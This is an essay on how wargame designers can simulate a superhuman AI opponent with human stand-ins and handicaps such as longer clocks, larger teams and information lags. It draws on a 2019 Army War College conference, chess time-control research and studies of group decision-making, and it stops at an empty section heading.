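# Using human players and handicaps to simulate a superhuman AI in wargames

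## Why and how people have stood in for AI in wargames

A wargame is a model of a conflict in which people make the decisions. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, try out plans, and think about equipment that nobody has built yet. Designers can represent most new equipment by adding a piece to the board and writing a rule for what it does. An artificial intelligence that plans better than any officer is harder to represent, because its advantage is making better decisions, and in a wargame the players make the decisions. Designers who have no such machine can have people play its part and give them more time to think, more teammates, or a better view of the board than their opponents get.

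Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres as a game, the *Kriegsspiel*. The chief of the Prussian General Staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced the game to the army, and other countries soon copied it.

### Players, sides and the umpire

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a scenario-based model of warfare in which the players' decisions and the course of events shape each other. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* adds that the players making the decisions must be human. If an automated system makes them, NATO calls the event computer-assisted analysis rather than a wargame.

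A wargame usually has two sides, Blue and Red, and a neutral person or team called the umpire (also the adjudicator or white cell). In a typical turn, each side receives a report on the situation, debates what to do, and submits its orders. The umpire then rules on what happened and sends out new reports. The umpire may base this ruling on judgement, fixed rules, a computer model, or what the players agree would happen.

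In many formal games the two sides sit in separate rooms and learn about each other only through the umpire, so the umpire decides how much each side knows and when. For example, in the games on submarine attacks against convoys that the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit ran from 1942 to 1945, players commanding the escort ships could see the game only through a restrictive screen, with the submarines' tracks hidden from them.

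A tabletop exercise is looser than a wargame. Players take roles and talk through a situation while a facilitator tells them what follows from their choices. In practice, the two overlap. The US Army War College's *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (Markley, 2015) describes a strategic wargame as a structured, facilitated interaction between experts, which many people would call a tabletop exercise.

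### Why a weapon is easier to add than a mind

The standard example of wargaming a future weapon is the aircraft carrier. Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College moved miniature ships around a tiled floor. To find out how carriers might affect a naval battle, a designer only had to let some ships launch aircraft and set the aircraft's range and chance of destroying a target. According to Liptak, in *The [AI]nformation battlespace*, the officers gave naval aircraft more speed, range and payload than the real ones had, and then looked for uses and tactics. By the time the United States entered the Second World War, the navy had played 136 such games, most with Japan as the opponent.

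Admiral Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific, told the college in 1950 that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks. (He was speaking to his hosts, five years after winning. As Liptak points out, the attack on Pearl Harbor had caught the country off guard, games or no games.)

A rule of this kind works because it changes what a piece can do. An aircraft with a longer range flies further no matter who moves it, and the players can discover how to use the extra range. No similar rule can make the players think better. If the designer writes a rule that Red now plans brilliantly, Red's players still have the same ideas as before. The designer could give them plans, but only plans that a human designer can think of. The UK Ministry of Defence lists this among the general limits of wargaming, stating that a game is only as good as its participants. That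 limit is the central difficulty in representing a planner better than any possible participant.

### The 2019 conference at the Army War College

In 2019 the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, brought together two dozen officers and civilian experts to work on how to simulate a superhuman AI in wargames. The main public account is Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain*, by a reporter who took part as an invited expert. The army paid his expenses, and he says some of the ideas in the article are partly his own. He attended under the Chatham House Rule, so he quotes participants without naming them.

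A week earlier, General Joseph Dunford, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told the college how hard it was to interest experienced commanders in something as untested and intangible as AI when they wanted weapons they could see and use immediately. The conference had been planned long before his visit, but it addressed the same problem. Participants were to find ways to mimic the effects of a military AI that the college's own designers could build into a computer simulation or tabletop exercise within ten months and without new money.

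The lack of money and the lack of any AI to put in the game were tighter constraints than the ten-month schedule. Ten months was not especially short. According to Markley, planning for a War College game starts about 100 days before play, and the college was running seven or eight games a year.

The organisers of a 2020 game hoped it would interest the army's leaders enough to back a larger and longer AI effort. "They just have to see it. Once they see it, the money will follow," one participant said. The UK Ministry of Defence warns against games that reinforce a preconceived answer, and a game meant to sell an AI effort risks doing that.

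Liptak, a writer on military affairs and science fiction, also attended and describes the two days. The guests included the novelist Linda Nagata, a historian of the online game *EVE Online*, and serving and retired officers. On the first day Andrew Hill, the college's chair of strategic leadership and one of the organisers, had working groups take the traditional principles of war (mass, surprise, unity of command and so on) and ask how AI would affect each. He told them not to feel bound by what AI could currently do. The groups broadly agreed that AI's biggest contribution on a battlefield would be the speed at which a force could process information. On the second day they considered how a game might simulate that speed.

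The consensus goes some way to explain the proposals that followed, which are heavy on speed and information.

There appears to be no public record that the 2020 game took place, so a list of proposals survives from the conference, but no results. Liptak writes that Hill left the college for the private sector and that his planned series of games would not go ahead.

### Two routes

Breaking Defense describes two ways of reducing the problem, while granting that neither removes it.

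One approach is to let a real but limited AI play in a simplified world. A computer wargame is far simpler than a war, so a present-day program might handle the game about as well as some future program would handle the war. The advantage is that the program chooses its own moves. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a review of game-playing AI, begins by noting that machines given enough recorded play or simulated experience could already match or beat the best humans at Go and StarCraft, then examines which features distinguish wargames from such test games. The conference's participants expected to reuse existing programs and plug in better ones as they appeared, through a standard software interface. Under NATO's definition, a game in which a program commands one side would only half qualify as a wargame, though that seems to me a dispute about terminology.

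The weak point is the step from the simplified world to the real one. Language models seem to offer a shortcut because they can read an ordinary scenario in plain English. They now help create detailed scenarios for the college's games, according to its online journal, War Room, but they have done less well there as planners. Military Strategy Magazine reports that, in experiments at the college with officers from a theatre army staff, the models lacked reliable calculation, real geospatial reasoning, and dependable memory beyond the text they can hold at one time. The experiments tested language models working alone, and such results go out of date quickly.

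The other approach uses no AI. People play both sides, and the designer gives one side an advantage that helps it out-think the other. The stand-in is the player or team that represents either the AI or a force with an AI's help. The stand-in's side is the AI side, and its opponent is the unaided side. A handicap is the rule that creates the advantage, and it may favour the AI side or burden the unaided side.

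The table lists the handicaps that Breaking Defense describes and one from Liptak, listening in on the enemy's planning. One handicap, report lag, is the number of turns by which a side's information is out of date. Another, order lag, is the number of turns before an order takes effect.

| AI ability | Device | What the unaided side experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks faster | A longer allowance on the clock each turn | Has to move sooner |
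| Considers many options at once | More players on the AI side | Has fewer people to think of plans and test them |
| Finds a wider range of strategies | The AI side posts the board online and collects suggestions | Can brainstorm only among its own members |
| Digests surveillance data quickly | A report lag for the unaided side | Sees the board as it was one or two turns ago |
| Automates routine staff work | An order lag for the unaided side | Waits a turn or two for its units to act |
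| Links distant headquarters | AI side in one room, unaided side in several | Passes every message through the umpire, perhaps with a delay |
| Gives a fuller and truer picture | A separate screen for each player | Sees less of the board, or sees it wrongly |
| Jams or hacks enemy networks | The umpire blocks or forges messages | Loses contact, or acts on false messages |
| Works out enemy intentions | The AI side listens to the other side's planning | Faces an opponent who knows its plans |

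Designers can combine handicaps. Breaking Defense suggests a game in which the AI side sees the current board and moves immediately, while its opponent knows only last turn's positions and can give orders only for the next turn.

The devices favor the AI side in two ways. Extra time and extra teammates give the stand-in a chance to play better. The lags make the opponent play worse without improving the stand-in's play, so the AI side can win with ordinary plans. A sponsor who watches only the result may not notice the difference.

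### Faster, more numerous, or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that greater-than-human intelligence might take, which are useful for checking the table. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom explains this last form by comparing humans with other animals, whose minds differ from ours in more than speed.

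Extra clock time corresponds to speed. If the stand-in has an hour to plan and the opponent has ten minutes, the stand-in behaves roughly like a person who thinks six times as fast. Adding players or asking the internet for moves corresponds to the collective form of superintelligence.

Better information does not fit any of the three forms. A commander who knows where the enemy is today has better reports than one who knows only where the enemy was yesterday, but not a better mind. Similarly, the order lag affects how soon units act on a plan that somebody has already made. Free communication partly fits the collective form, because many minds achieve little together if they cannot talk, but it adds no minds. The information devices can still be useful, since better and faster information may well be most of what military AI provides for some time, and the conference's consensus pointed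 that way. But a game that uses only these devices represents a well-informed staff, and its designer should not describe it as a game about superintelligence.

None of the rules the participants proposed was specifically for simulating the quality form of superhuman AI. The rules cover the other two forms and a good deal of information management. This is odd, because the participants did discuss quality. In Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*, a second article from the same conference, most of the examples are of machines that found *different* moves. The Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with a move that surprised every master watching. The poker program Libratus won with betting patterns that professionals had long decried, and people who tried to copy them often failed. One expert told the conference that a machine's proof that its plan was the best might be a search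 tree "so big that no human can look through it".

Extra time only helps a player find the best move they are capable of finding. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence of any one form could, given time, build the others, so enough speed might eventually amount to quality. But that would take far longer than the fifty extra minutes a stand-in has.

### Other ways of putting AI into a game

People stood in for an AI in at least one army wargame in 2019. That September, at Fort Benning in Georgia, a captain and four subordinates commanded a simulated platoon of 40 soldiers against a defending company of about 120. Breaking Defense's *AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame* (2019) reports that the platoon did badly with present-day equipment but won repeatedly without losing a soldier once it had dozens of drones and ground robots. The plan assumed an AI that would condense all the sensor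 data into a picture a commander could use. No such AI existed, so a white cell (a neutral team of people) read the data and texted the captain.

An army official on the project said this imagined AI made the whole thing work. The game isn't enough to confirm that, because the messages were introduced at the same time as the robots and a tenfold increase in the distance at which the platoon could spot and attack the enemy. It does show that the arrangement is practical.

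In another series of games in the same period, designers at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington also planned to have a person imitate an AI adviser. They ended up writing a simple program to do it instead, as they recount in *Mosaic wargame series* (OR/MS Today, 2019).

Two more methods are easy to confuse with using a stand-in. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to allow for remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous vehicles, and vehicles whose crews had AI help in seeing their surroundings. Players at the research institute RAND fought a baseline game and then an AI game. The remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that an enemy could easily exploit, and the players used robotic combat vehicles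 for armed reconnaissance, often explicitly as bait. This is the aircraft-carrier method, in which the pieces represent the AI's abilities and ordinary people plan for both sides.

In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran games in which 29 people with at least ten years in national security faced a fictional crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly assigned each player a briefing that either disclosed or omitted how far the rival had adopted AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, the resulting paper, reports no significant difference between the two groups' first responses or their estimates of nuclear risk. After heavy conventional strikes in the third round, however, the players who had not been told about the rival's AI chose a significantly more aggressive response.

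CSIS scripted the rival's moves in advance, so no one in those games faced a cleverer opponent. The AI appeared only in an intelligence estimate. This design is sensible for studying how people react to a rival's AI, though 29 players is a small number even for that. It doesn't give players the experience of losing to better plans, which a handicap is meant to provide.

### A scale for "better"

How much better does a handicap make one side? Chess has a standard unit for questions of this kind, the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the score that one can expect against the other:

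expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If a player is rated 191 points above an opponent, D/400 is about 0.48, ten to the power of −0.48 is about 0.33, and the expected score is 1/1.33, or about 0.75. The stronger player can therefore expect about 75% of the points over a long series, for example by winning three of every four games, or by winning half the games and drawing the rest. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so a 191-point gap gives the same expected score among beginners as among grandmasters.

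With such a scale, a designer could say whether a handicap is worth 50 points or 500, not only that it helps. But calculating a rating requires a long record of games under the same rules, which a dozen officers playing a staff wargame once do not produce. Any figure for the value of extra thinking time therefore has to come from games that people and programs play thousands of times.

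## Giving one side more time to think

Breaking Defense suggests giving the AI side in a wargame more time each turn, using a chess clock or just a stopwatch. A chess clock is a pair of linked timers. When a player moves and presses a button, that player's timer stops and the opponent's starts.

The side that represents the faster mind spends longer at the table. This may confuse observers, but table time is different from game time. If a turn represents ten minutes of battle, the stand-in's hour at the table represents the thinking a fast machine would do in those ten minutes.

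### Thinking longer and moving more often

A mind six times as fast as a person's could use its speed for depth or for tempo. In ten minutes, it could work out one plan as carefully as a person could in an hour, or it could make six ordinary plans one after another, each responding to what had just happened.

A longer clock represents only depth, because both sides still give orders once a turn. To represent tempo, the designer has to let the AI side act more often. The 2019 conference emphasised fast information processing, which sounds at least as much like tempo as depth, but Breaking Defense describes only the clock, with no rule for extra turns. Depth suits a game about planning a landing weeks ahead, while tempo suits one about air defence, where the situation changes before the staff finish discussing it.

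Unequal time limits are easy to run. The umpire gives both sides their reports at the same moment, collects the unaided side's orders after ten minutes and the AI side's after forty, and resolves both sets together, so the AI side's orders take effect no later than its opponent's. The designer also needs a rule for a side that runs out of time. In chess that side loses, but in a wargame its units could keep following their previous orders.

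The unaided players have to wait thirty minutes, and they will keep planning if they can still see the map. Chess players also think during their opponent's turn, and JayRod points out in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, that extra time should be worth less against an opponent who does this. The umpire can reduce this extra planning by taking the map away.

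To give the AI side an advantage in tempo, a designer can split each turn in half and let every unit cover half its usual distance in each part. Both sides give orders at the start of the turn, but only the AI side may give new ones at the halfway point. The more obvious rule, letting the AI side move twice for each of its opponent's turns, would also let its tanks drive twice as far, which extra thinking time could not do.

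A simpler version lets the AI side change its orders after the other side has committed. Both sides hand in written orders. The umpire tells the AI side what its scouts would see as the enemy starts to move, and the AI side may then rewrite, say, two of its orders. The umpire should not show it the enemy's written orders, because that would represent knowing the enemy's plans rather than reacting quickly. (Order lag, which a later section covers, creates a similar advantage by slowing the other side.)

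### What hurrying costs a chess player

There appear to be no measurements of how much extra time helps in a staff wargame. Chess has many, because the same people play at several speeds and a chess program, or engine, can check their moves. In classical games each player usually has two hours or more. Rapid games allow between ten minutes and an hour, and blitz games less than ten minutes.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared rapid and classical chess games between the same top grandmasters. The rapid games, from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, allowed less than 30 seconds a move on average, while the classical games allowed about three minutes. The researchers used a chess engine to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the engine's choice. A move that is one pawn worse is about as serious a mistake as giving away a pawn. The grandmasters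 made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones.

Chabris and Hearst called the difference "definite and substantial", but Gobet disputes that in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. He argues that the players had lost more than five-sixths of their time, yet made fewer than two extra blunders per 1,000 moves. Losing that much time, in his view, should have hurt them more if their strength came mainly from calculating ahead. He concludes that grandmasters depend heavily on recognising patterns, which takes little time.

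An earlier paper, Gobet and Simon's *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), reported similar evidence from matches in which Garry Kasparov played several members of a national team at once. He had far less time per move than in a tournament, but his results implied a rating only slightly below his usual one.

Gobet concedes, however, that the blunder counts catch only gross mistakes, and that at the top level small errors may lose more games than blunders do. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, uses a method that also counts small errors. His model compares a player's moves with an engine's evaluations and estimates the Elo rating at which people normally play that well. Compared with classical games, which allow about 150 minutes a player, the estimate was 240 points lower in rapid games (about 25 minutes) and 575 points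 lower in blitz games (about five minutes). Both figures have a margin of about 25 points. By this measure, people play much worse when they hurry, even though they make few outright blunders.

In an individual match, a player can do better with less time. In 2018 Magnus Carlsen kept his world title by winning three tiebreak games in a row, played with a quarter of the usual time. Regan judged in *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) that Carlsen had plausibly played better in those games than in the twelve slow ones before them. Three games are a very small sample, but a single wargame is an even smaller one.

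Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, list five studies in which both experts and novices tended to find better moves with more time. One of these, *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012), used tactical chess problems. According to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated?* (2012), the researchers varied how long players could deliberate before choosing a move, and the results favoured thinking over going with intuition.

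van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, tested a related idea, that strong players rely more than weak ones on fast processes such as recognition. If so, hurrying both players ought to favour the stronger. But other research has found that players' ordinary ratings predict their results less well as games get faster, which suggests that slow thinking matters to strong players too. A designer who invites experienced officers and then gives them five minutes a turn may lose much of what they were there to contribute.

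### Games with unequal clocks

In most of this research, both players had the same amount of time. The closest parallel to giving one side more time in a wargame is on the chess site Lichess, where tournament players can "berserk", or give up half their time before the game starts. *Fair time handicaps*, an article on the site, analyzes tens of thousands of games in which only the stronger player did this. Players who halved their time performed 155 points below their rating in five-minute games, 168 points below in three-minute games and 293 points below in one-minute games.

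These players chose when to give up their time, probably when they felt confident, so the figures may be somewhat off. The author also used the figures to set clocks for a tournament among five friends. The strongest player, rated 2217, sometimes had about one minute against the weakest player's four (both gained two seconds a move). The higher-rated players scored 10½ points from 20 games, almost exactly the even result the handicaps aimed for. The author accepts that 20 games are too few to prove anything.

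### Why long thinks go with bad moves

One large study, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022), seems to contradict all of this. It analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional games, comparing each player's moves within the same game. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a fall of about 2.3 percentage points in the chance of playing the engine's best move. The fall was still 1.6 points after the study controlled for the time left on the clock and how hard an engine judged the position to be.

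Regan found the same pattern in more extreme form at a world championship for children under eight, where the average rating was about 1600. The children played at roughly world-championship level when they moved within ten seconds, and worse than a bright beginner when they thought for five to ten minutes. They moved at once when the right move was obvious and stopped to think when they were in trouble, so the pattern doesn't mean that hurrying improved their play. An engine's measure of difficulty may not capture what a person finds hard.

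Sunde and colleagues compared moves that took equally long in similarly difficult positions, which is the more useful comparison for the wargame device. They found that players did better when they had more time left, but only by about 0.6 percentage points for every extra ten minutes.

Good players also know when to spend their time. Russek and colleagues studied about 12.5 million online games. They measured the benefit of thinking in each position as the difference in winning chances between the move an engine chose after a very shallow search and the move it chose after a deep one. Players spent longer on positions where this benefit was larger, and stronger players adjusted their time more closely to it.

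A time budget for the whole game can be more useful to the player standing in for the AI than a fixed allowance each turn. A player who gets forty minutes for each of six turns may waste most of that time on turns that need little thought, whereas a player who can divide the same four hours freely can spend ninety minutes on the turn that decides the game.

### Converting time into rating points

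If each doubling of thinking time raises a player's strength by the same number of Elo points, the value of a longer clock is

points gained = s × log2(R)

Here R is the AI side's time divided by the unaided side's, log2(R) is the number of doublings in that ratio, and s is the number of Elo points each doubling adds. A 4:1 ratio is two doublings, so if s is 60, it adds 120 points. If the sides are otherwise equal, the Elo formula gives the AI side an expected score of about 67%. If games also cannot end in a draw, the unaided side would still win about one game in three.

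The figure of 60 is an assumption. In a forum post, JayRod attributes it to the chess programmer Larry Kaufman and recalls other estimates of 72, 75 and perhaps 100. All of these estimates are for engines, not human players, and a forum post is weak evidence even for engines.

The human data give higher values. Regan's classical players had six times as much time as his rapid players, or about 2.6 doublings, and played 240 points better. That is a gain of about 93 points per doubling. Between his blitz and rapid games, the gain is about 144 points per doubling. The table shows what these values would imply if they held at every length of game.

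| Source of s | Points per doubling | Expected score with a 4:1 clock | Time ratio needed for 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 60 | 67% | about 10,000:1 |
| Regan, 25 to 150 minutes | 93 | 74% | about 390:1 |
| Regan, 5 to 25 minutes | 144 | 84% | about 47:1 |
| *Fair time handicaps*, 2.5 to 5 minutes | 155 | 86% | about 36:1 |

Doubling thinking time helps less as games get longer, so none of these rows can hold at every length. The same is true of engines. A contributor to a discussion with Blass (2026), *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, explains that a player who already thinks long enough to play almost perfectly has little left to gain, and that players change their minds less and less often as they get more time. So 93 is probably too high for a stand-in who already has an hour a turn, and 60 is a reasonable guess.

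The last column uses 800 points because that is roughly the rating gap between the best engines and the best human players. Sunde and colleagues give ratings of 3544 for the engine Stockfish 14 and 2856 for Carlsen in December 2021, a gap of 688. In January 2026, a TalkChess user put the newer Stockfish 17.1 at 3600 on a rapid list and almost 3800 on a blitz list, which is about 740 and 940 points above Carlsen's 2021 rating.

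All of these gaps are approximate. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, explains that the two lists are separate pools of players, and that a rating measures strength only relative to others in the same pool. Any comparison between engines and people has the same problem, because engines get their ratings by playing other engines.

If s is 60, simulating an 800-point gap takes about 13 doublings of thinking time, or roughly 10,000 times as much. The stand-in would need about ten weeks a turn if the unaided side had ten minutes. Limiting the stand-in to an hour a turn would leave the unaided side about a third of a second.

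A much easier way to produce a gap of that size is to make the unaided side play badly. By Regan's figures, a five-minute player performs 575 points below a classical one, and judging by the Lichess figures, cutting the five minutes to two would probably lower performance by about 200 more. Very roughly, then, a grandmaster with two and a half hours would lead an equally good grandmaster with two minutes by as much as Stockfish leads Carlsen, but would still be playing ordinary grandmaster chess.

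### How the clock can mislead

The easiest mistake is to hurry the unaided side until it makes errors that no real staff would make. In three-minute online games, according to *How the Evaluation and Clock impact Results of Blitz Games*, it makes little difference whether a player has two or three minutes left. Results drop sharply at around 10 to 30 seconds, when even a winning position is no longer safe. The ratio between the clocks is therefore a poor description of the handicap. Forty minutes against ten and four minutes against one are both 4:1, but the shorter game mostly tests which side panics.

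Hurrying may also produce the wrong kind of mistake. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) reports an experiment in which less skilled chess players had more trouble with tactical positions than with strategic ones, especially under time pressure. If hurried officers behave similarly, they will make tactical errors, such as forgetting to guard a bridge or sending a unit down a blocked road, and the AI side will win because of those errors rather than because it had the better strategy.

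A designer can reduce both problems by finding out how long a competent team needs for a normal turn, then giving the unaided side that much time and the AI side more. Time spent reading reports and writing out orders should not count against either side. *Fair time handicaps* makes a similar correction, adding 30 seconds to both players' clocks because moving real pieces takes time that online players don't need.

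The AI side may also have no use for its extra time, because a team that has agreed on a plan may spend the rest of the hour tidying it up. Gobet recalls the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's remark that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. The amateur had 180 times as long, or about seven and a half doublings. At 60 points per doubling, the extra time should have been worth about 450 points, but it did not make up for Euwe's greater skill.

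Chess figures may not carry over to wargames. Chess players see the whole board and know exactly what each move will do, and professionals have practised for most of their lives. Officers in a staff wargame have to guess where the enemy is, and the umpire's dice affect their results, often under rules they learned that morning. Chance weakens the link between good decisions and good results, so extra time might improve a player's results less in wargames than in chess. On the other hand, people who are new to a game may gain more from extra time than experts do, if only because they can reread the rules.

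## Giving one side more players

Breaking Defense suggests using extra players to simulate an AI that weighs many options at once. The added players may think of a plan that nobody else at the table would have, whereas extra time lets the same people improve the plan they already have.

A machine that considers a thousand plans has to generate them and then choose one. Extra players can help with either task, and it matters which task the designer assigns them.

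The designer should add people to the AI side rather than remove them from the other side. A commander who has to read every report and write every order alone will probably lose through overwork, and the designer will learn little from that loss about fighting a cleverer enemy.

### Ways to organise the extra players

In the simplest arrangement, everyone on the AI side sits at one table, openly discusses the situation and agrees on orders, as a real staff would. People can build on each other's ideas, but only one can speak at a time, and if the group hears the senior officer's plan first, it may spend all its time on that plan.

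Alternatively, each player can write a plan without talking to the others, and a commander then picks one. This is the closest match to a machine that weighs many options, because all the options exist before anyone chooses between them. The umpire should give every player the same report, and should limit each plan to about half a page so that the commander has time to read them all.

The AI side can also collect suggestions from an online crowd, as participants in the 2019 conference proposed. In 2026, someone commenting on a design for a large live game about AI risk similarly suggested letting "chat", the online audience, play the AI. The commenter expected an audience working together to take in and pass on far more information than the players in the room could.

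A crowd has practical drawbacks. The unaided side can read a public discussion, so the designer has to keep that side's players offline or restrict who can see the discussion. Crowds are also slow, and a military sponsor may not want its scenario on the internet.

### What the best of several plans is worth

Having players propose plans separately can help a team find a better one. Suppose the quality of plans follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the players work independently and the team always recognises the best plan. Then the best of two plans is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The figure rises to 1.03 for four plans, 1.42 for eight and 2.51 for 100. For comparison, about one plan in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean.

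Real teams pick the plan that *looks* best. Let ρ be the correlation between how good a plan looks to the team and how good it is, so that ρ is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for picking at random. The plan that looks best out of eight will look 1.42 standard deviations better than average, but on average only a fraction ρ of that lead is real. The gain is therefore

gain = ρ × (the average lead of the best of n plans)

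| Number of plans | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Choosing well matters as much as having many plans to choose from. Choosing among eight plans with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.71, and choosing among four with ρ = 0.7 gains the same to within about 0.01. A poor judge (ρ = 0.3) choosing among a hundred plans gains only slightly more.

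So a designer with four extra players could have them test plans instead of writing more. They might play the enemy against each plan for ten minutes, then tell the commander what went wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would raise ρ, but an increase from 0.5 to 0.7 would be enough to match the benefit of four more plans.

Doubling the team is a weak handicap, because the unaided side can also choose between plans and the handicap is only the difference between the two sides. If the AI side has eight planners, the unaided side has four, and ρ is 0.5 for both, the AI side leads by 0.71 − 0.51, or 0.20 standard deviations.

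This assumes that the players think independently. Officers who took the same course and read the same doctrine tend to have good and bad ideas on the same problems. If the correlation in quality between any two of their plans is 0.5, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, and eight such players do no better than four independent ones.

Nobody appears to have measured how much plans vary in quality in a staff wargame, so there is no way to convert these gains into Elo points. The gains are useful for comparing ways of organising a team.

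### Teams against individuals in experiments

Psychologists have used a similar calculation since 1955, when Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon proposed a benchmark for groups that solve puzzles. If one person has a probability p of finding the answer, a group of n people should find it with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

because the group needs only one member who finds it. If p is 0.4, a pair should succeed 64% of the time and a group of four 87%. The benchmark is called "truth wins", since it assumes that everybody recognises the right answer as soon as somebody says it. In the terms used above, ρ is 1.

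Groups usually do worse than the benchmark of what their members should achieve working separately. Cooper and Kagel (2004), in *Are Two Heads Better than One*, recount that a classic 1932 experiment found groups of four better at puzzles than people working alone. When later researchers applied the benchmark to that experiment and similar ones, the groups rarely beat it and mostly fell below it. The usual explanations are that some people leave the work to others and that combining everyone's contributions is hard.

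Cooper and Kagel then tested teams in a game with an opponent, which is closer to a wargame than a puzzle is. Students, mostly undergraduates, played an established firm or a rival thinking of entering its market. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low. The rival sees only how much the firm produces, and wants to enter if the firm's costs are high. Beginners playing the firm usually chose the output with the best immediate payoff. They were slow to see that the rival would infer their costs from their output, and that a different output could keep the rival out. Some students played alone, and others played in pairs that had three minutes to agree by instant message.

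In an easier version of the game, pairs at first played strategically 12.5 percentage points more often than individuals. The gap shrank to 4.8 points with practice, and pairs stayed well below the truth-wins benchmark. In a harder version, pairs roughly matched the benchmark after the researchers adjusted for the pairs' stronger incentives. Pairs did best when they switched to the harder game after learning the easier one. They then beat the benchmark, while individuals who made the same switch did slightly worse than beginners.

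Cooper and Kagel suggest that teams may do better on harder problems because the harder game takes two insights, and each partner can supply one. Suppose a person has an even chance of having each insight. Someone working alone then solves the problem 25% of the time, and truth wins predicts 44% for a pair. But if the partners can pool their insights, the pair succeeds whenever each insight occurs to at least one of them, which happens 56% of the time.

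This is a good argument for letting players talk. When players only submit separate plans, one person has to come up with each whole plan. A sensible compromise is for everyone to write a plan alone, read all the others, and then discuss and revise them together.

In their messages, pairs of students often explained their choices by imagining how the rival would see them, which suggests that talking helped them take the rival's view. In the easier game, 27 pairs reasoned this way when they first played strategically, and none of them went back to naive play at their next chance. In a later experiment with a repeated game, Cooper and Kagel (2022, *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games*) gave some players a silent partner who had no say, and those players behaved much like people playing alone. Extra officers who only watch the commander are therefore unlikely to add much.

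These results may carry over only partly to a wargame. The students played the same short game at least 18 times, and the pairs' advantage in the harder version grew with practice, but a staff team usually plays its scenario only once. Wargame plans are also harder to judge than puzzle answers. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) note in their review, *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals*, that groups do particularly well on tasks where members can easily see that an answer is right. Nobody can prove that a plan for crossing a river is the best one, so ρ is probably well below 1.

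Kugler and colleagues also note that groups tend to go over information most members already have and neglect facts that only one or two people know. In one experiment they describe, groups made more mistakes than individuals when deciding whether to keep putting money into a failing project. A large AI side might therefore ignore its one logistics expert, or keep reinforcing an attack that has already failed.

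A very large team may work better as several small ones. In *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2008) had 825 people play six games in which everyone gained by coordinating. They found that teams coordinated with other teams much more efficiently than individuals did with other individuals. A designer with twelve players could try four teams of three.

### Larger teams play differently

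Groups differ from individuals in how selfishly they choose, as well as in how well they decide. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choice that standard game theory predicts, which is often the more selfish one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. Kugler and colleagues report that groups betrayed more often than individuals in nearly all of the main series of experiments. They list several proposed reasons: group members may encourage each other's greed, expect worse behaviour from another group than from a person, and feel less personally responsible.

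This is a serious problem for a game about crises. If an AI side of twelve players strikes first against an unaided side of three, observers may conclude that AI makes war more likely, when the cause could be that twelve people were deciding together.

A team's decision rule can matter even more. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) had teams of five choose between fighting and giving way in a simplified international crisis. Some teams decided by majority. Others fought unless all five members voted against it. The two rules led to significantly different outcomes.

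The voting rule could have a large effect. If each member independently votes to fight with probability 0.3, a majority votes to fight about 16% of the time, but at least one member does so about 83% of the time. Real players change how they vote when the rule changes, so the actual gap may be smaller. The teams made the best choice given their opponents' behavior more often than single players did, but the outcomes of their games were no closer to the standard theoretical prediction.

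Both sides in a wargame should therefore make decisions in the same way, whatever their size. The simplest way to ensure this is to give one commander on each side the final say.

### Crowds against chess champions

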